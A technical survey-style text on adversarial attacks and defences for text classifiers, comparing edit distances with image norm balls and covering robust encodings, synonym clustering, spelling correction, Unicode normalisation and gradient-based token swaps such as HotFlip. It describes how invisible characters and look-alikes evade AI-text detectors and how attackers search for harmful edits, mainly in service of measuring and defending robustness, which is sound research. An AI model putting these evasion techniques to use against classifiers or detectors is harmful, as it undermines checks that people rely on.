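Word attacks draw their replacements from a list of candidates for each word. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual sources. WordNet and HowNet are hand-built databases of how words relate. Counter-fitted GloVe is a set of word embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A masked language model proposes words that fit a gap in the sentence, but these can change the meaning, since "bad" fits "The film was ___" as well as "great"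 does. Attackers then filter the candidates, for instance by part of speech or by how similar the new sentence is to the original.

The length of the candidate list strongly affects an attack's results. Zhan and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, and raised the number of candidates per step from 10 to 50 while changing nothing else. The attack succeeded 19% more often and needed 121% more queries to the model. They point out that one well-known attack used 8 candidates and its successor used 50, so some of the successor's reported improvement may come from the longer list.

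Token attacks edit text with tokens from the model's vocabulary. Since a token may be a fragment of a word, the edited text may contain strings that aren't real words.

Paraphrase has no natural unit to count. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 perturbations in 11 families, from doubled spaces and altered date formats to full rewrites by a language model. Such catalogues exist partly because researchers keep reimplementing the same perturbations with small differences, which makes their robustness figures hard to compare.

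### Levenshtein and Hamming distance

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo".

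A program can compute the distance from the front of the strings:

1. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
2. If the first characters match, drop both and compare what is left.
3. If they differ, drop the first character of one string, of the other, or of both. Take the smallest of the three resulting distances and add 1.

The same procedure works on words or tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the ℓp norms don't directly apply to text but that Levenshtein distance is a proper metric. It is zero only for identical strings, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two strings is never greater than the sum of their distances to any third string.

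All strings within Levenshtein distance k of a text form a ball, much as all images within ε of an image do. If only lowercase letters and the space are allowed, "the film was good" has 928 strings within distance 1: the sentence itself, 469 insertions, 442 replacements and 16 deletions. By a rough count, it has more than ten billion within distance 4.

Hamming distance is simpler and counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. For such sequences, Levenshtein distance is never larger than Hamming distance and can be much smaller. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses both distances to measure how closely a model's output repeats its training text, and gives an extreme case. If a sequence has 50 distinct tokens and the first moves to the end, every position changes, so the Hamming distance from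 the original is 50. The Levenshtein distance is 2, since one deletion and one insertion are enough.

### Substitution is an ℓ0 ball

Hamming distance between texts corresponds to ℓ0 distance, one of the measures used for image perturbations. If each token is represented by its index in the vocabulary, the Hamming distance between two texts equals their ℓ0 distance, the number of entries that differ. If tokens are represented as one-hot vectors, each substitution changes two entries, a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1, so h substitutions give an ℓ0 distance of 2h.

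Letting an attacker replace up to k tokens therefore means giving them an ℓ0 ball. They may change only k entries, but each by as much as they like. The same formula counts the ball in both media. For T positions with V possible values each, the number of sequences with exactly r changes is C(T, r) × (V − 1)^r, where C(T, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of T. Adding this up from r = 0 to k gives:

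| Changes allowed | 50 tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | CIFAR-10 image, 3,072 values, 256 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,599,951 | 783,361 |
| 2 | about 1.25 trillion | about 307 billion |

A word-substitution attack most closely resembles an image attack that changes a few pixels drastically, rather than the ℓ∞ attack used in the standard benchmark. The analogy does not extend to insertions and deletions, because these image attacks never add or remove pixels.

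### "Discrete against continuous"

The usual explanation for how text differs from images is that images are continuous and text is discrete. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues gave this explanation in an early survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), and Zhan and colleagues repeated it in 2024.

Stored images are discrete, as text is. The set of permitted variants of a CIFAR-10 image within an L∞ distance of 8/255 is finite, but with about 10^3780 members it is far larger than most edit spaces.

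For comparison, Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 variants of "the movie was miserable" under their typo rule. This is the product of the number of variants of each word, 78 × 182 × 78 × 390. In "the", only the h can change. An attacker can insert a letter next to it in 51 distinct ways, replace it in 25, delete it, or leave the word alone, which makes 78 variants. A word of n letters with no doubled letters has 26 × (2n − 3) variants.

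Across SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the mean number of variants is 10^97, a figure dominated by the longest sentences. If the number of variants grows at the same rate per word as in the four-word example, a 20-word sentence has about 10^43, and it takes about 45 words to reach 10^97. In both cases there are far too many variants to check one by one, but both numbers are negligible compared with 10^3780.

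Images and text are both discrete, and the size of the set doesn't distinguish them. But discreteness matters more for text, because an attacker can ignore the small gaps between pixel levels but not the gaps between words.

### The differences that remain

Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) note that an image attacker's ε can be arbitrarily small. Stored images do have a minimum change of 1/255, but nobody would see a change of that size. The smallest possible change to text is one whole edit, which can already do harm.

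In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and allowed changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value in pictures and one character in text. With one character changed, an ordinary CLIP model sorted news articles by topic with 44.5% accuracy, and adversarial training of its text encoder raised this to 63.3%. The two limits are separate choices, and the study does not establish that one character is equivalent to 2/255.

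The size of the smallest step also affects how an attack works. In the linear account of image attacks, thousands of tiny shifts add up to a large change in the output, whereas a text attacker can make only a few edits, so each must have a large effect. If a simple classifier adds up one weight per word, replacing word a with word b shifts the score by w_b − w_a, and k replacements shift it by at most k times the largest such difference.

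Kuleshov and colleagues explain why large differences are easy to find. When a vocabulary is very large compared with the training data, many words correlate with a label by chance, and an attacker can swap those words in. Random replacements do little damage, as with random noise on images. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, a network scored 94.7% on clean text, 94.5% after random replacements and 33.2% after adversarial ones, with about a tenth of the words changed.

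Brightness levels have an order, which a thermometer code preserves. Alphabetical order is no use for measuring distance between letters, because b is no closer to a in meaning or appearance than z is. Levenshtein distance therefore counts every replacement as 1. When it is applied to whole words, replacing "film" with "movie" counts the same as replacing it with "bicycle".

The ERP distance, which *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) adopts, relaxes this and applies to sequences of real vectors. Replacing one vector with another adds the norm of their difference to the distance, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its own norm. On one-hot vectors with the ℓ∞ norm, each of these edits adds 1, which gives ordinary Levenshtein distance. On embeddings, replacing a word with a similar one adds less than replacing it with a dissimilar one. Whether embeddings measure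 similarity of meaning well enough for this is a separate problem.

Every CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the 500th value always describes the same spot. In text, inserting one word changes the length and moves every later word along by one place. A budget of three edits also needs a specified unit, because a model usually reads tokens while a typist produces characters. Jones and colleagues point out that different typos in the same word can split it into different numbers of tokens, so one character edit may amount to several token edits.

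**Weight.** The ℓ∞ rule lets every pixel value change by up to the same amount, which is reasonable because few photographs depend on one value, but sentences often depend on one word. Some edit spaces therefore restrict which letters or words can change. Jones and colleagues protect the outer letters of each word, based on psychological studies of reading, and many word attacks leave stop words (common grammatical words such as "the" and "was") unchanged. The 2024 character attack exploits the unevenness by inserting a space at each position in turn to find where the loss changes most, then concentrating its edits there.

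### Six ways to change "The film was good"

| New sentence | Character edits | Word edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm was good | 1 | 1 | Different subject |
| The flim was good | 2 | 1 | Kept, with a typo |
| The film was bad | 3 | 1 | Reversed |
| The film was not good | 4 | 1 | Reversed |
| The movie was good | 5 | 1 | Kept |
| It was a good film | 14 | 4 | Kept |

Inserting "not" takes four character edits (three letters and a space) and reverses the verdict, while changing "film" to "movie" takes five and barely changes the meaning. Any character budget that allows "movie" therefore also allows "not good" and "bad". Counting words is no better, because five of the six changes are then the same distance from the original.

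Besides being imprecise, edit distance can make perfect robustness a defect. Suppose a classifier of film reviews keeps its label for every sentence within one word edit of "The film was good". It must then give "The film was not good" the same label, so it gets one of the two wrong. The ball of radius 8/255 around an image has a milder form of this problem, since some attacked images no longer fit their labels. A small radius avoids most such cases for images, but one edit is already the smallest radius for text.

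The example is hand-picked, but Tran's measurements support the same conclusion. A language model judged whether 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts had the same meaning. The correlation between its verdicts and the edit distance was −0.37, where −1 would mean that more editing always went with less preserved meaning. Most of the pairs came from perturbations intended to preserve meaning, so a wider mix might show a stronger correlation.

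### Recent definitions of a text neighbourhood

Researchers have responded by adding conditions to the distance or by dropping it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues add a condition in their 2025 study of CLIP. Their training neighbourhood contains only strings that are within k character edits and introduce no new English word. In the table above, this condition rules out "firm", "bad" and "not", but also "movie", and leaves little except misspellings.

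The condition is still useful. Training the text encoder without it lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%, and training with it lowered accuracy less. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions that contain the class names, so an encoder that has learned to ignore the difference between two real words will presumably confuse the classes those words name.

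Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, keeps the form of the norm ball but offers three distances. Typical budgets are 1 to 5 substitutions for Hamming distance and 1 to 10 token edits for Levenshtein distance. Even one token edit is enough to insert "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. The third is a semantic distance, equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.2. Maloyan warns that its value depends on the embedding model.

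*Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive language models are to the wording of prompts, allows any perturbation that neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. The correct answer therefore stays the same by definition, which is also the first function of the norm ball for images. But *Brittlebench* uses no distance, so its set of allowed perturbations has no radius that researchers could shrink when the task is too hard or report beside a result.

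### One scale for edits and continuous perturbations

Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, tried to express edits in the units of a norm ball. They matched each edit to the continuous perturbation that disturbs a model equally:

1. Replace some words in a text and measure how far the model's output moves.
2. Go back to the embeddings of the original text and run PGD on them inside an ℓ2 ball, raising its radius ε from zero in steps of 0.01.
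3. Stop when the output has moved about as far as it did under the edit, and record ε as the size of that edit.

The search usually found a match, though Li and colleagues discarded 8% to 25% of the edits, depending on the dataset, model and kind of edit.

The number of replaced words predicted ε poorly. In one news story about Apple recalling laptop batteries, an attack that replaced five words changed BERT's classification from science and technology to business, with 81% confidence. After five random replacements, BERT still classified the story as science and technology, with 90% confidence. Over all the data, Kendall's rank correlation between the number of replaced words and ε was between 0.44 and 0.52, where 1 means that both measures rank the edits in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Two standard measures of sentence similarity correlated with ε about as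 well or slightly better, at 0.44 to 0.60.

Li and colleagues then trained a network, PerturbScorer, to predict ε from the original text and the replacement words. Its predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.70 to 0.83. The size of an edit, measured by ε, is therefore fairly predictable, but the number of words changed captures only part of it.

This ε is not yet a text version of the image radius, because it depends on how the model reacts, whereas an image radius is fixed before anyone picks a model. It also doesn't measure whether the right answer has changed. An inserted "not" would have a large ε for a good classifier, which should react strongly to the word, and a tiny ε for one that overlooks it. Li and colleagues caution that two perturbations with a similar effect on a model need not be equal in nature.

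The scale also depends on the kind of text. A scorer trained on random replacements in news articles and tested on random replacements in film reviews reached a correlation of 0.48, about the same as the 0.49 from counting the replaced words.

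## Encodings that merge perturbed inputs: clusters of pixels and of words

A defender can cancel an edit without measuring it. If a program gives a text and all its misspellings the same code before a classifier reads it, the misspellings can't affect the result. Image researchers round pixel values for the same reason. In both fields, merging inputs also removes differences that the classifier needs, which lowers accuracy. How much accuracy falls depends mainly on whether the inputs fall into groups with gaps between them.

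### Clusters of pixel values

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats every kind of pixel rounding as clustering. A codebook lists the permitted values, or codewords, and a program replaces each pixel with the nearest one. Pixels with the same nearest codeword form a cluster. An attack has no effect unless it moves at least one pixel into another cluster, so the codewords should be far apart. They must also represent each image well enough for a network to recognise it.

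Chen and colleagues rounded the inputs to ordinarily trained networks and attacked them with BPDA, using an average of all the codewords, weighted towards the nearest, as the smooth substitute for rounding. The bound ε was 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy, first for the original network and then for one retrained on rounded images.

| Dataset and levels per value | Clean | Under attack | Clean, retrained | Under attack, retrained |
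|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 (no rounding) | 99.17 | 0.00 | – | – |
| MNIST, 2 | 98.76 | 75.39 | 99.09 | 80.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 (no rounding) | 95.01 | 4.20 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 92.71 | 6.72 | 94.22 | 13.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 83.66 | 9.12 | 92.27 | 28.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 38.30 | 18.05 | 80.38 | 46.44 |

On MNIST, encoding pixels with two levels lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point and stopped the attack on three quarters of the images. On CIFAR-10, eight levels lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and raised accuracy under attack by 5. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale photographs of clothes, fell in between. Two levels raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 38.07% at ε = 0.1 and lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%.

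Retraining improves the CIFAR-10 figures, but adversarial training without rounding improves robustness more. Mądry's adversarially trained network kept 45.50% accuracy at 8/255, a radius four times as large, and rounding its input to 16 levels raised this only to 47.11%.

Fixed levels don't depend on where the pixel values lie. Suppose an image had a single pixel, with values near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 would turn both classes into 1, while codewords at 0.6 and 1 would keep them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore also built codebooks from the data. Their algorithm picks the most common colour in the training images, discards all colours close to it, and repeats with the colours that remain.

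Learning the codebook improved accuracy on clean images but not robustness. With eight levels for each of the three colour values, or 512 colours in all, accuracy was 83.66% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 9.12% under attack. With a learned codebook of 500 colours, it was 91.21% on clean images and 9.01% under attack.

### How far apart the clusters must be

Chen and colleagues prove that rounding works when the true codewords are far enough apart. They assume that every pixel starts as one of a few true codewords at least Γ apart, that noise then moves it by at most Γ/8, and that Γ is more than 16ν, where ν bounds the error of the learned codebook. With high probability, an attacker who can move each pixel by up to 5ν then can't change which codeword it gets.

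The noise is at most 2/16 of Γ, the attack is less than 5/16, and the error in the codeword is less than 1/16. These add up to less than half of Γ, so the pixel is still closer to its own codeword than to any other.

MNIST nearly meets this condition because its pixels are mostly black or white. In the median image, an attacker can change the codeword of only 47 of the 784 pixels. CIFAR-10's training images contain about four million distinct colours, with no visible gaps between them. With a codebook of 300 colours, an attacker can produce about 300^276, or 10^684, coded versions of the median image.

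A cleverer codebook probably wouldn't change this for a network with ordinary training. Chen and colleagues illustrate why with another one-pixel image, whose range of values is divided into m narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. With far fewer than m codewords, each cluster mixes the two classes and accuracy falls, but with about m, neighbouring codewords are so close that an attacker can easily move the pixel from one to the next. They argue that ordinary networks face the same problem, since almost every image has a differently labelled one very near it. The argument is informal, but the CIFAR-10 results fit it.

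### Proof by listing the codes

Where the clusters are well separated, rounding also makes it possible to prove robustness. A program first lists the codewords that each pixel could be rounded to after an attack. An attack can move a pixel at most ε closer to another codeword and at most ε farther from its current one, so the list needs only the codewords whose distance from the pixel is less than the distance to the nearest codeword plus 2ε.

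With codewords 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, an attack can raise a pixel of 0.1 to at most 0.4, so that pixel always rounds to 0. A pixel of 0.3 can be raised to 0.6, so it could round to either codeword. The program then runs the network on every combination of possible codewords. If the network gives the right label each time, no attack within ε can succeed on that image.

With this method Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method they cite, which was much more complicated. But the number of combinations doubles with every undecided pixel. At ε = 0.2 they certified 24.96% of the images, and at 0.3 only 4.31%. The share at 0.3 was low mainly because they didn't check the 95.67% of images that had more than 2^25 combinations. They found a wrongly classified combination for just 0.02% of images.

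### Clusters of words

Jones and colleagues cite this work as a counterpart to their own method for text, Robust Encodings. An encoder replaces each word of a sentence with a code, and a model such as BERT then learns its task from the coded sentences. The encoder doesn't depend on the task, so a defender can build it once and put it in front of many models.

An encoder needs stability, meaning that a sentence and all its permitted misspellings get the same code, or at most a few different ones. It also needs fidelity, meaning that different sentences keep different codes, so that a model can still do its task. An encoder could be perfectly stable by giving every sentence the same code, but it would be useless for the task. Leaving every string unchanged preserves all the information but gives no protection against misspellings.

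Jones and colleagues sorted 100,000 common words into clusters. The code for a cluster is its most frequent word, so BERT still receives English words as input. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that could not have come from any listed word gets a placeholder.

Their example uses the words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". An attacker can turn "at" into "aut" by inserting a letter, and "aunt" into "aut" by deleting one. Since "aut" could have come from either word, full stability requires the same code for both. Likewise, "at" and "abet" need the same code because both can become "aet", and "abet" and "about" need the same code because both can become "abot". So "at" and "about" get the same code even though they have no misspelling in common.

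The first version of Robust Encodings applies this reasoning in full. It links any two words that share a misspelling and gives one code to each connected component, meaning all the words connected by a chain of links.

The second version, agglomerative clustering, gives up a little stability for more fidelity. It starts with every word in its own cluster and keeps merging the pair of clusters that most improves γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab, with γ set to 0.3. Stab is minus the number of codes that a word and its misspellings can produce, averaged over words and weighted by their frequency. Fid is minus a penalty for words that share a code.

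For two words with frequencies p and q, the penalty for merging them is 2pq/(p + q). If each word makes up 1% of all text, the penalty is 0.01. If one of them is instead a word that occurs once in a million words, the penalty is only about 0.000002. Rare words therefore tend to join common ones, while common words stay apart. In the example, "at" and "about" can have separate codes, and only the rare word "abet" has misspellings that lead to both.

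### Exact robust accuracy

If each word can have one typo inside it, a film review has too many variants to run BERT on all of them. After encoding, most reviews have fewer than nine possible codes, and 66% have just one, so a program can run BERT on every code and check whether any of them changes the answer.

This gives the robust accuracy rather than a bound on it. Jones and colleagues made only one approximation. They counted any sentence with more than 10,000 possible codes as a failure, which affected 0.009% of the test examples. The table shows averages over six language tasks, in per cent.

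| System | Clean | Under a heuristic attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | – |
| Spelling corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | – |
| Connected components and BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Agglomerative clusters and BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The heuristic attack tried only a few misspellings per word, so plain BERT's true robust accuracy is at most 6.6% and probably lower. The true gain is therefore probably larger than the gap between 6.6% and 71.3%.

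The encoding lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points overall, but the drop varies a lot by task. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 85.0%. On one that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 84.6% to 69.1%, perhaps because the answer more often depends on a single word. The guarantee holds only for the permitted typos. It covers "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable", in which two words have lost their first or last letter.

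On each of the six tasks, an attacker could do all the remaining damage with typos in just four words, lowering accuracy as much as by attacking every word.

### Why small changes chain together

Neither paper applies the connected-component rule to pixel values, but doing so is simple. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can turn the stored values 0 and 16 into the same value, 8, so a fully stable code must treat 0 and 16 alike. The same holds for any two values at most 16 apart. All 256 values therefore form one component, and the only fully stable code is a constant, which makes all images identical. Reducing ε to 1/255 doesn't help, because an attacker can still turn each value into the next.

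Small perturbations also connect whole images. Thirty-two steps, each changing pixel values by at most 8 levels, are enough to turn any image into any other, so an encoder that gave each image the same code as everything in its norm ball would give all images the same code. This applies to learned image tokenisers as well as to rounding.

A real defence needs to be stable only around images that people actually use, and most of the images on a path from a cat to a ship are not among them. Two groups of pixel values that occur in those images stay separate if the gap between them is wider than 2ε. In a purely black-and-white digit the gap is 1, so two codes are fully stable for any ε below 0.5. MNIST scans contain some grey pixels, which is why 47 pixels in the median image can still change code.

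Strings of letters would chain too if every string were a word, but English uses few of the possible strings. There are about 11.9 million strings of five lowercase letters, while the dictionary in Robust Encodings has 100,000 words of all lengths. Most of the intermediate strings that would link two long words are therefore not words.

Short words are more likely to be one typo away from another word. "Bat", "bet", "bit" and "but" are all one typo apart, as are "film" and "firm", and "good" and "gold". These merges help explain why connected components reduce clean accuracy by 13.5 points. The protected outer letters limit the merging, because no chain of permitted typos can lead from "good" to "bad". The norm ball has no such fixed part, since it lets every pixel value change.

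Edits that freely rearrange a word's inner letters do not chain, because two rearrangements in a row can produce nothing that one could not. Each word therefore belongs to a closed group with the same first letter, last letter and inner letters. Giving each group one code merges "united" with "untied" but with no word outside the group. With this encoding, Jones and colleagues measured 81.4% for both clean accuracy and robust accuracy against this attack. Plain BERT scored 86.2% on clean text and 15.7% under a heuristic attack.

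So stability is cheap when the permitted changes form closed groups, and expensive when small changes add up to large ones.

### Synonyms

Synonyms chain too. "Film" can mean "picture" and "picture" can mean "drawing", but "film" doesn't mean "drawing".

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, break such chains by assigning codes to words in order of frequency, starting with the most common. For each word without a code, their program finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 among counter-fitted word embeddings. The word takes the code of its closest neighbour that already has one, or becomes a new code if none does. The program then gives the same code to any neighbours without one.

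The result depends on the order in which the program visits the words. Suppose a word has two synonyms that are not synonyms of each other. If the program visits one synonym and then the word itself, all three can share a code. If it visits both synonyms first, they can get different codes, and the word's code then differs from that of one of its synonyms, so an attacker can exploit the difference by swapping the two. Wang and colleagues found that a random order made the defence much less robust, though still better than none.

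In tests, the encoding made BERT much more accurate under attack. Three synonym attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.3% to between 24.5% and 40.7%. With the encoding, it scored 89.5% on clean text and 89.3% under each attack. On questions in ten subject areas, BERT scored 15.7% under the worst attack without the encoding and 66.4% with it. A smaller network did less well on the film reviews, scoring 66.4% under the worst attack.

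These figures are less certain than the 71.3% for typos because they come from three attacks on samples of 200 texts. Wang and colleagues didn't list all the possible codes, although this would often be feasible because the encoder works word by word, and Jones and colleagues expect their framework to extend to synonyms. An attacker with a different source of synonyms could also find pairs that the clusters separate.

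The drop in clean accuracy may be small partly because of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news stories with arbitrary ones, a network's accuracy at classifying their topics fell by only 2.4%. They take this as evidence that loose clusters do little harm, which is reasonable for topic classification but may not hold for tasks where one word decides the answer.

Some clusters probably group words that are only very loosely related. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the candidate substitutes for "on" from counter-fitted embeddings, which include "per", "circa", "days", "into", "during", the French "sur" and the Spanish "sobre". The list is longer than the ten neighbours that synonym encoding allows, so not all of these words would share a code. Accuracy under attack peaked at a distance of 0.5 and fell beyond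 it, so larger clusters eventually do harm.

### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector also maps many strings to one word, but it can use the rest of the sentence to choose the word. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a spelling corrector in front of a classifier and compares the idea with quantisation and thermometer encoding. All three reduce the number of different inputs an attacker can produce.

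Word-level models already merge some perturbed inputs, because they replace every word outside their vocabulary, including most misspellings, with the same unknown-word symbol. A model that takes characters or pieces of words as input receives a different input for each misspelling, which gives an attacker more to choose from. One typo per film review lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-level network, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which uses pieces of words.

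The corrector of Pruthi and colleagues represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so scrambling those inner letters does not change the representation. For a word outside its 10,000-word vocabulary, it can keep the word as typed, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with the neutral word "a".

To compare these fallbacks, Pruthi and colleagues defined a measure called sensitivity. They ran every permitted misspelling of a word in a sentence through the corrector, counted the different inputs that reached the classifier, and divided by the number of misspellings tried. The table gives sensitivity as a percentage, with BERT as the classifier.

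| Fallback for unknown words | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy, one typo | Accuracy, two typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as typed | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Larger recogniser | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The fallback that gets the most words wrong gives the most robust classifier. It replaces each unknown word with a neutral one, which discards the original word but leaves the attacker with the fewest options. This is the same trade-off between stability and fidelity, and it lowers accuracy on clean text. In a test on pairs of news sentences, the neutral word replaced some correctly spelled names, and accuracy without any attack fell from 89.0% to 84.0%.

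Correction held up less well when Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, with 35.3% accuracy in their table. On film reviews, the corrector had 75.0% accuracy against a single typo, while agglomerative clusters had 80.7% against a typo in every word. A perfect corrector would do better than both because it would lose no information. But when a corrector uses context, a typo in one word can change how it corrects another, so a program can no longer list the possible outputs word by word. The corrector's accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst possible typos.

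*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models on typing errors in Korean, where each keystroke adds a letter to a syllable block. Accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, and larger models did no better. Some errors break up the block, which makes them easy to spot, but others produce a different valid form and can be detected only from context.

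### Characters that look the same

Merging works best on edits that nobody can see. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied such edits as attacks on language systems. They are possible because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains characters with no visible form and many that look alike. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) uses four kinds of edit against models that read program code:

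- Invisible characters between the visible ones.
- Look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".
- Backspace characters, which remove a neighbouring character from the display.
- Direction marks, which display reversed text in its normal order.

Strings that differ only in invisible characters form a closed group. Deleting those characters makes the strings identical, and no chain of such differences leads outside the group. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested this on nine detectors of AI-written text. Inserting invisible characters into human-written documents led one detector to flag 98.5% of them as AI-written. Deleting the characters brought this down to 1.0%, the detector's normal rate, and restored 97% of the documents exactly.

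Deleting invisible characters can alter text in some languages, because their scripts use these characters to control how letters join. The Unicode Consortium's security standard has a section on the contexts in which to allow them.

Unicode defines several normal forms, which are standard ways to rewrite equivalent characters. The broadest, NFKC, turns a Gothic "𝔗" into a plain "T". But *Stringalign* (2026) points out that these forms don't merge look-alikes such as the Cyrillic and Latin "a". Unicode has a separate list of confusable characters for those.

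Shill and Nandi compared that full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters, with a table of 47 pairs. The full list reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the small table 61.8%. But the full list also altered 15% of untouched documents, compared with 3% for the small table, and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human authors. The small table did not increase these errors in any detector, and it restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its normal rate.

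Chaining explains at least part of the difference. A capital "I" looks like a lowercase "l" in many typefaces, so the full list puts the look-alikes of both into one group and converts a disguised "I" to an "l". The small table leaves more disguised characters unchanged but creates fewer new errors.

Appearance and meaning can also conflict. The long "ſ" of old printing stands for "s" but looks like "f". NFKC turns it into "s" and the list of confusables turns it into "f", one of 31 disagreements that paultendo found in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The list is meant for comparing strings, and pkg.go.dev's *confusables* (2020), a software library built on it, repeats the standard's warning against showing the converted text to users. NFKC also loses information, as when it turns "x²" into "x2". *Data interference* (2025) adopts NFKC but cites a description of it as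 "destructive" for this kind of loss.

How much these tools merge depends on the script. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) measured this on watermarks, which hide a message in the choice between look-alike characters. An attacker can also use any choices that remain after the text is normalized. NFKC left 36% to 53% of the watermark's capacity in Chinese, Japanese and languages in Arabic script. Merging confusables left 13% to 21% in Greek, Thai, Hebrew and several others, but 44% to 49% in languages that use the Latin alphabet.

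Once similar characters count as well as identical ones, characters no longer fall into closed groups. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) introduced an attack that replaces characters with their nearest neighbours in a space of visual features. This is about as close as text comes to a norm ball, and it has the same problem, because a series of small changes in shape can link characters that look nothing alike. One way to avoid this is to have the model read the visual form of the text. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists a translation system that does this, along with Robust Encodings, among experimental encodings from 2020 and 2021.

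Another approach is to keep the variants and train on them. A model's tokeniser normally splits a string in one standard way, but an attacker with access to the tokens can split it differently. All of these splits join back into the same string, so a defender could merge them by splitting that string again in the standard way. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) instead trained language models on randomly varied splits and found that this made them substantially more robust.

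A clean-up program also merges only the edits its designer anticipated. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested one built around four known families of attack, with rules for invisible spaces, Cyrillic look-alikes, repeated words and suspicious phrases. It found that such programs miss new variations. A character table cannot undo a change of wording. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, cleaning restored none of the documents, and the share of AI-written texts that one leading detector caught fell from 74% to 30%.

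## Searching discrete inputs with gradients

If an encoder maps all the permitted edits of a sentence to only a few codes, a program can try every code and check whether any causes an error. Most text models have no such encoder, and there are far too many permitted edits to check, so an attacker has to search. PGD searches well on images because it can change every pixel value slightly in the direction the gradient gives. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so discreteness might protect a text model, or it might only slow the search for existing errors.

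For classifiers, the evidence mostly suggests that discrete inputs slow the search. Attackers mainly use gradients either to estimate the effect of swapping one item for another, or to optimize a mixture of items that they round to discrete ones at the end. Researchers have tried both methods on encoded pixels and text.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A network that receives one-hot vectors multiplies them by weights, so it could also process vectors with entries other than 0 and 1. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the entries for items not in the input. Replacing item a with item b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by approximately g_b − g_a, to first order, where g_a and g_b are the gradients for those entries.

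Suppose a vocabulary has three items, A, B and C, and the input contains A. If the gradient is (4, 8, 20), replacing A with B should raise the loss by 8 − 4 = 4, and replacing A with C should raise it by 20 − 4 = 16, so the attacker chooses C.

Discrete Gradient Ascent, which Buckman and colleagues designed for their encoded pixels, applies this rule to a whole image. It starts each pixel value at a random level within ε of the original. At every step it computes one gradient, scores all the levels within ε of the original, and moves each value to the level with the highest score. With a thermometer code, a level's score is the sum of the gradients for the digits that are 1, so the scores of neighbouring levels differ by the gradient for one digit.

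*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) used the same estimate to attack character-level text classifiers. One forward and one backward pass score every possible replacement. For a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is nearly 1.6 million swaps, which an attacker without gradients would have to test one at a time.

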